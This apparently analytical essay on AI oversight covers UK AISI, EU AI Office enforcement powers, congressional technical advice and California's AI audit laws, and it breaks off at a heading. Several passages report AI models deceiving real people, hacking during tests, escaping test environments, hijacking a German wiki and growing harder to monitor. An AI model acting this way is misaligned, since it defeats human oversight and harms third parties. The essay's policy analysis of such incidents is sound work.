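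Publishing the incident probably helped AISI's credibility more than the incident hurt it. AISI named its own errors within a week, though it could have warned GitHub and the maintainers privately and said nothing in public. Silence would have carried a risk because some of the evidence was public, but a stranger who came across a malicious code submission would have had little reason to connect it with the British government. By O'Neill's standard, the episode counts somewhat against AISI's competence but in favour of its honesty. An institute's criticism of a developer is also easier to believe when the institute has criticised itself in the same document.

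### Whether AISI can afford to publish

AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who broadly admire AISI, write that this way of working "has been under threat". The obvious worry is that AISI will hold back any finding that might jeopardise its access. A developer could put pressure on AISI without making a threat, by offering the next model a week later or leaving the filters on, because the testers would understand the reason.

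The record since August offers some reassurance that AISI can criticise developers without losing access to their models, and that it does not soften its findings to keep that access. After AISI's August report publicly described Mythos 5 deceiving real people, Anthropic worked closely with AISI on the October investigation, and AISI tested later Claude models with their filters off and their full reasoning visible. The August report also covered OpenAI's models, and AISI published a separate evaluation of Astra in September. The October paper ranked Mythos 5 worst in one of its tables, and AISI declined to endorse Anthropic's more flattering explanation for its newer models.

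Developers also have reasons to cooperate. AISI finds flaws before attackers do, and a company that refused it access would have to explain why. AISI's name also makes a system card more credible. When the American government suspended Fable in June, Anthropic cited AISI's testers in its defence.

But outsiders can't see what AISI chose not to publish, and more frank reports wouldn't fill that gap. The August and October reports also posed little risk to Anthropic. It had already disclosed similar incidents of its own in July, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes it calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents. Nothing on the public record shows what would happen in a harder case, where AISI wanted to publish a damning result a few days before a major launch and the developer wanted to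 bury it. AISI could help outsiders judge what it withholds by publishing yearly counts of the serious flaws it reported, those the developer fixed before release, and those AISI agreed to keep secret.

A developer's goodwill is also not always enough, because the American export controls of June applied to AISI's staff regardless of Anthropic's willingness to work with them.

### Moves towards legal powers

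In October 2026 the British government announced plans that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to AI incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). That month it also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies are based.

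*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, lists ten gaps in British oversight of AI. They include the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The government doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

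A legal right to inspect models would address the objection that AISI depends on companies' goodwill, since it could publish a harsh report and still see the next model. The right would be harder to enforce against an American company than against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. AISI might also get less help than it does now. Companies currently switch off filters, show the model's full reasoning and lend their own researchers' time, but a company that cooperated only because the law required it could offer only the minimum. A good law would therefore specify what access companies must give, including how long testers have before a launch.

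The committee was right to list the power to stop separately from access. With only a right of access, AISI could have insisted on more time with Fable in June and finished the universal jailbreak it had started, but Anthropic could still have released the model.

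## The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers the British institute lacks, but it has struggled to hire people who can use them. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and opened in 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. By late November it had sent several sets of questions, but the Commission had not announced any test, order or fine.

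### From a question to a fine

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
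|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents, test results and answers | When it needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a large-scale risk |
| Order measures (Article 93) | Make a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; an order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
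| Fine (Article 101) | Impose a fine on the developer | If the developer breaks the rules, misleads the Commission, refuses access or disobeys an order |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer a request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 101 covers careless breaches as well as deliberate ones. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards in a system card usually risks little more than embarrassment, but the same exaggeration in a reply to the Commission could lead to a large fine.

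The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for far more access to a model than OpenAI gave METR. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a test. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see, and more. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers were doing, so that the developer can't learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

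In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and allow at least 21 days for a reply, compared with the 90 minutes and a phone call Anthropic had in June.

The powers over general-purpose models began on time, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has delayed other parts of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

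### What the Code of Practice requires

Most large developers show they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests.

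A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

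The first exception suits a cheaper version of an existing model better than a new frontier model, which can usually do more than anything before it. The second is more worrying, because evaluators are scarcest for the most specialised risks, such as biological weapons. The developer also chooses the evaluators, which is a problem with American proposals for private auditors too. But the developer has to send the AI Office a report on the model that includes these evaluations, so the office can at least see how thorough they were.

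By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still show the Commission that it complies with the law by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's to identify gaps, and warns that companies outside the code may get more questions and more requests for access.

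### Seventy-one people

Two units handle most of the AI Office's work on frontier models, one on compliance and the other on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reported that together they had 71 staff in August 2026 and expected about 40 more posts during 2027. Earlier that year Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

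That is more specialists than the whole American centre employs, but the American centre doesn't have to enforce a law. Transformer reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the two units. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The units would have about 111 people if every new post were filled.

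Pay is part of the problem. The office's job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, which is good pay in European academia but far below what developers offer. AISI's pay is not much better, but it had about 90 technical staff by August 2025. The office's other hiring constraints probably hurt it as much. Its staff have to be EU citizens, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The office also faces political pressure to balance the 27 member states, and applications take so long that some candidates accept other jobs. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the summer of 2026.

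The office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including on loss of control and cyberattacks. For an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission can pick experts from a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement.

When it appoints experts, the Commission has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. Developers can object to an expert they think is unqualified or biased. The twelve-month test is sensible, but many of the most experienced evaluators would have trouble passing it because they got their experience by working with developers. Since the Commission only has to consider such contracts, it could still appoint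 an evaluator with recent ties, but it would then face the same complaints as METR.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They applied through an open call and serve renewable two-year terms. No country could have more than three members, and the Commission preferred the underrepresented sex when candidates were equally qualified. The citizenship rule for staff doesn't apply to the panel, and 13 of its members come from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. The Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests on its *AI Scientific Panel* page.

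Members must be independent of AI developers, and most are academics. But the panel also includes people from organisations that developers invite in, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Abate, the AI Office's own scientific adviser, is also listed as a member. It is reasonable for such people to advise, provided they stay out of decisions about companies they have worked with.

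The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under Article 90, the panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model should be in the most strictly regulated class but isn't. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission may then use any of its powers, including evaluating the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work.

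The panel has apparently issued no alerts so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions none. Alerts were supposed to matter most in the year before the Commission got its full powers, when it planned to rely on them to monitor models (Bertuzzi, 2025), but the panel did not exist for ten of those twelve months.

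Since August the office has been able to open an inquiry without an alert from the scientific panel, so alerts are less necessary. An alert would matter most if the office were reluctant to act, perhaps because it feared a trade dispute with the United States. It would put the experts' reasons on record and make it harder for the Commission to claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

### The first cases

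Until its powers began in August, the Commission could not compel developers to give it access to their models. It welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in the spring, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described the offer as a sign of how much European regulators depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic later voluntarily offered the cybersecurity agency access.

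The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August. It asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

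In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's break-ins because the documents they had handed over voluntarily were insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The requests, to which the panel contributed questions, required the companies to describe every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

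These questions go further than METR's investigation could, because OpenAI had restricted what METR could examine.

The companies may have a legal defense, however. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. OpenAI says it never meant to release the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials and may not cover an escape. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release, though that model played only a small part in the attack.

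The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. OpenAI filed a report with the EU after its agents took over a German wiki, but nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that such a case has no obvious reporting deadline, because the law defines a serious incident by its consequences. A safety regulator should want to hear about a model that escapes, even if it does no damage. If the lawyers are right about the research exemption, the EU has weaker powers over the stage at which the summer's incidents happened than over finished products.

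### Whether powers are any use without experts

Critics can fairly say that the office has so far produced only paperwork. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance by checking evaluation results and how much computing power a developer used, and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines (Uuk). Even if a developer answers a questionnaire about a test fully and truthfully, only someone who understands the test will notice if it is badly designed.

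Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the Commission insists the law is strong enough because it can threaten massive fines or bans. But a large fine deters lying only if exposure is likely enough. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If a false report about a test gained it €100 million and the fine were its only concern, lying would be unprofitable only if the chance of exposure were above 100/600, or about 17%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance would need to be higher in practice. Legislators can raise the fine, but the chance of exposure depends mostly on the people who read developers' answers and run the tests.

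The evidence that legal powers attract experts is mixed. Sixty well-qualified experts joined the panel, and the safety unit recruited people from Google and AISI. But at least two of the office's staff left in 2025 for an institute with no legal powers. Money, speed and the freedom to hire foreigners seem to matter more to candidates than the power to impose fines.

The office's powers have done more to make developers disclose information. Officials could tell without running a model that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents were inadequate, and they could then demand better ones, which neither METR nor AISI can do. But the companies disclose to the Commission, which has to protect their trade secrets, and the public hasn't seen their answers. Outsiders will learn more about the office's competence from its first evaluation of a model, if the office publishes enough for other experts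 to criticise.

### How other countries compare

Europe has better rules than means of checking them, which is not unusual. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. They searched public sources for evidence on 130 specific points, such as whether a country has a law on general-purpose models or an official channel for reporting incidents, and graded each country on 22 broader indicators.

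Countries did best on institutions and organisation. Their weaker areas included verification and compliance, technical evaluation, and accountability. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards. Just over 40% had them for independent verification, fewer than 40% for adversarial testing and safety audits, and about a quarter for reporting incidents.

Some of the study's contributors have a stake in its results, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Baidu, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the EU's scientific panel. The study doesn't rank countries, so favouritism is less of a worry. A bigger limitation is that it mostly measures whether arrangements exist. It credits EU law separately to France, Germany and Italy, although all three depend on the same AI Office to enforce the rules for frontier models. Its evidence for independent verification includes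 national schemes for accrediting the firms that certify companies' management systems. Such a certificate shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, not that anyone has tested its models. The share of countries that could independently check a frontier developer's safety claim is therefore probably well below 40%.

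## How legislators get technical advice

Legislators decide what powers and money an AI regulator gets, but few of them have any technical training. They rely on staff, companies, campaigners and academics, who often disagree. The US Congress had its own office for weighing technical advice, but closed it in 1995.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, amid controversies over supersonic airliners, missile defence and pollution. The office's own *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* also traces the OTA's origins to tension between Congress and the executive branch. Members found the executive's growing science budget hard to oversee. They had no experts of their own, so they had to get the facts about a programme largely from the agency that wanted the money for it.

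In its last year the office had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that committee chairs typically requested studies and the board approved them. Staff then assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, and sent drafts to reviewers. The report usually set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one.

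One example is *Electric Power Wheeling and Dealing*, a May 1989 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* describes it as a report on expanding power grids. "Wheeling" means carrying another company's electricity over one's own lines. The office compared five ways of organising the industry, from modest changes in regulation to a fully competitive market, and examined what the grid would need under each. Members could then argue about how much competition they wanted while agreeing on what was technically possible. In 1992 Congress passed a law that let regulators order utilities to carry competitors' power, though the report was at most one influence among many.

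Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending. AIP (1995) reported that Senate leaders were seeking to cut $200 million from a budget of $2.4 billion. The Office of Technology Assessment accounted for less than 1% of that budget, but closing it would provide 11% of the savings. Senator Connie Mack, who led the effort, argued that the office produced information that was already public and that other agencies could collect. Some Republicans also thought its reports took too long, or had resented its criticism of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plans.

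Amo Houghton, a Republican who sat on the office's board, replied that no other agency could take on its work. Charles Bowsher, the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), said it was "not too feasible" for his agency to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The Senate wanted to cut GAO's budget by a quarter, which gave Bowsher a reason to say this, but he was probably right, because such a cut would have made extra work hard to take on.

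The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began trial technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members of Congress. *The OTA Legacy*, from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), distinguishes OTA's deeper technical studies from GAO's evaluations of existing programmes and CRS's quick information. OTA had an interest in appearing irreplaceable, but the distinction was fair at the time.

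GAO's new team has partly filled the gap by writing long technical reports with policy options, as the old office did. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and to create an office for a congressional science adviser. The academy did not evaluate reviving the old office, because GAO had been building a replacement, according to CRS's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress still lacks the old office's board, on which senior members of both parties had to agree to a study before they knew what it would find. Congress could restore the board without a new law, because it stopped funding the office but never repealed the act that created it.

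The original reason for the office also applies to AI. The federal centre that tests frontier models belongs to the executive branch, and in August 2026 members of Congress started asking why it had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News. GAO could help them find out because it has a legal right to see federal agencies' records, though it has no similar right to see AI developers' records.

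### Understanding AI and knowing whom to ask

Legislators vote on medicines and bridges that they couldn't design themselves. For most technical questions they only need to know whom to ask, but even that is difficult. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed a new agency to license powerful models. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the senator recommendations. Legislators who don't know any independent experts can easily end up letting the industry choose its own regulator.

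Legislators can safely leave some details to staff, provided that somebody checks them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on frontier AI, says at one point that the bill covers developers with access to 10²⁶ floating-point operations *per second*. The bill's threshold was actually the total number of operations used to train a model. The fastest scientific supercomputers are tens of millions of times slower than 10²⁶ operations per second, so a law worded that way would have covered nobody. Few legislators would have noticed if the bill had contained the same error.

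A legislator needs to know what a computing-power threshold stands for. Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, and it gets worse as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Someone who doesn't know how training works can understand this in five minutes and know to ask who will update the threshold.

### Fellows, lobbyists, hearings and technical members

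Congress gets some of its technical staff through fellowships, in which an outside organisation pays a scientist or engineer to work in a congressional office, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed fellows since 1973. Newer programmes, such as TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, specialise in technology. A fellow can explain a draft bill the same day, whereas a study by the former Office of Technology Assessment could take a year or more.

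In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about AI catastrophes, had funded Horizon fellows in congressional offices working on AI policy. Critics said this network drew Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination, and pushed it towards licensing rules that would favour the largest developers. Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their views and that its funders had no say in who was chosen or where they worked.

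This answers the charge that the foundation gave orders, but not that it influenced who advised legislators. A programme can attract like-minded applicants without screening anyone. But the industry has done something similar. Politico later reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for a group of AI fellows at AAAS. Congressional offices could at least disclose who pays the people drafting their bills, and Congress could also pay them itself. Twenty fellows at, say, $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, about a seventh of the old office's last budget.

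Company lobbyists know the most about how a rule would work in practice, and they are good at finding faults in a draft because their clients will have to comply with it. They have less reason to point out a loophole. A legislator can check whether an objection is sound without trusting the lobbyist who raised it, but can't easily discover what the lobbyist left out.

Hearings are better for holding people to account than for learning. Members usually get about five minutes each, and the parties choose witnesses who will support them. But a good question can produce a fact that no report contains, as happened when the House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the Anthropic order.

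A few members of Congress need less help. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to put the federal testing centre into law, studied computer engineering at Caltech, earned a master's degree in AI and ran a video game company. He can tell when a witness is dodging a technical question, and colleagues can ask him about it. But he also answers to his party and voters, and a degree from the 1990s is of limited help in judging the quality of a modern evaluation. An election could also remove much of Congress's knowledge of AI.

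### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

Most of the leading American AI developers are based in California, where legislators passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down. They would also have had to hire outside auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these requirements. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, or posed an imminent danger to the public, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

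Famous experts disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but LeCun opposed it, as did the Stanford researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Li thought it would harm academic research and models that anyone can download. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told KQED that the bill focused on existential risk at the expense of discrimination.

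Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". His point about small models was a fair criticism of the threshold, but a weak reason to leave large models unregulated. Newsom said he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

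Newsom then asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier models. Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes led the group. Although Li had been a prominent opponent of the vetoed bill, the group's report, published in June 2025, supported regulation. It recommended making companies disclose more, partly because tobacco companies had hidden their own research on smoking and cancer. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, the report also found outside risk evaluations especially important because developers do not always volunteer information about their safety practices and testing.

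Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used the report to rewrite SB 53, a narrower bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. The table traces the report's main recommendations from the version of the bill the committee considered in July to the final law.

| Working group's recommendation | Bill in July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks and safety practices | A published safety protocol and a report on each new model | Kept |
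| Report serious incidents | To the attorney general within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Kept, but the main reports go to the state's emergency office |
| Protect whistleblowers | Covers employees and contractors | Covers employees whose work involves safety risks |
| Have outsiders assess the risks | Yearly audits from 2030, of whether developers follow their own protocols | Dropped; developers only describe how they use outside evaluators |
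| Don't rely only on computing power, and keep thresholds up to date | Adds a revenue threshold of $100 million; the attorney general can update the definition | Raises the revenue threshold to $500 million; a state department can only recommend updates |

Most of the recommendations that survived require companies to disclose information. Those that would have let outsiders check or change what companies do were less likely to survive. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* cites Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, as saying the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI and business groups opposed it and argued for a national policy instead.

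SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish staff who report it.

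This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the company still writes the promise. A vague framework is therefore safer for a developer than a precise one, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over the word "autonomy" illustrates. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. The EU's maximum fine for any frontier developer is at least €15 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a harmful model that cost $100 million in computing.

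### California's audit debate in 2026

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), another staff analysis, reports that legislators removed audit requirements from two bills besides SB 53, one on health care and one on companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner. Newsom vetoed a third. Business groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no agreed standards. They had a point, but few people will train as AI auditors or write standards for them until someone is required to hire auditors. The clause dropped from SB 53 would have allowed more than four years for that work.

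In 2026, an early version of California's SB 813 sought to establish a profession of AI auditors, with a seven-member commission to write their standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other industry that uses AI. This was a good objection, but legislators are at least as likely to lack that knowledge.

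The final law, SB 813, has no commission and gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An auditor may take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on the register from carrying out the audits the law covers.

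However, SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0. OpenAI supported both laws, a year after opposing SB 53. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed them because it thought they would add Californian standards to national and international ones that were still developing.

In its 2025 *SB 813*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the bodies that the bill, as then written, would have licensed. Fathom's interest doesn't make licensing a bad idea, but the committee's note shows how useful it is for legislators to have staff who look into a sponsor's interests and publish what they find.

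California did make audits compulsory for companion chatbots. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after SB 813, requires their operators to have independent child-safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The state therefore requires an outside check on whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager, but not on whether a frontier model's safeguards would stop someone from making a biological weapon. Auditors would be equally new to both jobs. Legislators probably found the danger to teenagers easier to picture and heard fewer famous experts say it might not exist.

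Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers (StateScoop, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The auditors check whether developers comply with the law, and the public sees only a summary of their findings. In December, California legislators proposed the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

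### Three reports by scientific panels

Governments have also commissioned reports to tell lawmakers what experts collectively think.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | US science council's report on AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, led by Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | A council appointed by President Trump |
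| Who pays | Mainly the British government | The United Nations | The US government |
| How it records dissent | The text describes where experts disagree | No set procedure for minority opinions | Past councils usually issued one report in everyone's name |
| Use so far | Legislative staff in California cited it in support of SB 53 | Meant to inform yearly UN talks on governing AI | None known; the White House had commissioned it by November 2026 |

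The International AI Safety Report, first published in full in January 2025, doesn't recommend policies. Its most useful contribution in California was a clear description of the "evidence dilemma": acting early on limited evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. The committee's staff quoted this passage twice. That is more influence than most scientific reports have on a law, though the staff could have reached the same conclusion without it.

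The UN panel represents far more countries than the other two groups, and its members serve in a personal capacity. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Avoiding prescriptions makes it easier for governments that want different things to agree, but also makes the reports easier to ignore. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, so Congress seems unlikely to rely on its reports.

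President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's members as the country's "foremost luminaries" in the field. The order that created the council put two of the president's advisers in charge, and the White House announced the first members in March 2026. Their report may be excellent, but they advise the president, and Congress created its own technology office partly to avoid relying on the president's advisers. The report would be more convincing if it listed the members' investments in AI companies and included the reasons of any members who disagreed.

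### When expert disagreement should stop a law

Disagreement among experts matters to a legislator only if it affects whether the law is worth having. Suppose that a disaster would cost $1 billion and that a strict safety rule would halve its probability, at a cost of $20 million a year. The rule is worthwhile if the yearly probability of disaster, *p*, satisfies

0.5 × *p* × $1 billion > $20 million,

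which means that *p* has to be above 4%. If one expert puts it at 1% and another at 10%, the legislator can't decide without working out who is closer to the truth. But suppose a disclosure rule would cost only $500,000 a year and reduce the probability by a tenth. It is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%, so both experts should support it.

These numbers are invented, but the choice between SB 1047 and SB 53 was similar. Li opposed SB 1047, and the group she helped lead then recommended much of what became SB 53. Experts who disagree strongly about the danger can still agree on a cheap precaution. A legislator who hears only that "experts are divided" would miss this.

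The calculation can justify almost any rule if the imagined disaster is large enough. For a disaster costing $1 trillion, even the strict rule is worthwhile at a probability of 0.004%. Legislators should therefore ask for evidence that a rule would reduce the risk, which gets less attention than the size of the risk. Newsom made this kind of objection to the threshold in SB 1047, and an amendment could have dealt with it.

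Some disagreements aren't for experts to settle. Hanna and the supporters of SB 1047 differed partly over whether preventing catastrophes or preventing discrimination should take priority. Researchers can show how likely each is, but voters elect legislators to choose between them. In this case legislators didn't have to choose, because they could have passed laws on both.

Waiting makes sense when better evidence is coming and little is likely to go wrong in the meantime. Newsom's veto led to a report within nine months and a law within a year, a reasonable delay. In his veto message, Newsom also cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, but a legislator still waiting for the institute's assessment of American models would have learned little.

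Experts may also disagree because the companies hold most of the evidence. If a legislature refuses to act until experts agree, companies have a reason to keep their results private, as in the working group's tobacco example. Uncertainty caused by undisclosed evidence is an argument for a disclosure law.

When experts disagree, legislators should not pass a law that is expensive, hard to reverse, and helpful only if one side is right. But they can still pass a version that takes effect later and use the time to find out more. The audit clause that California dropped from SB 53, for example, would have given auditors until 2030 to develop standards, and legislators could have repealed it if the auditors failed.

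## The White House accord of September 2026 and self-regulation

A government that doesn't want to choose between experts can ask the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to control their own models and let outsiders check the controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

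### What the companies promised

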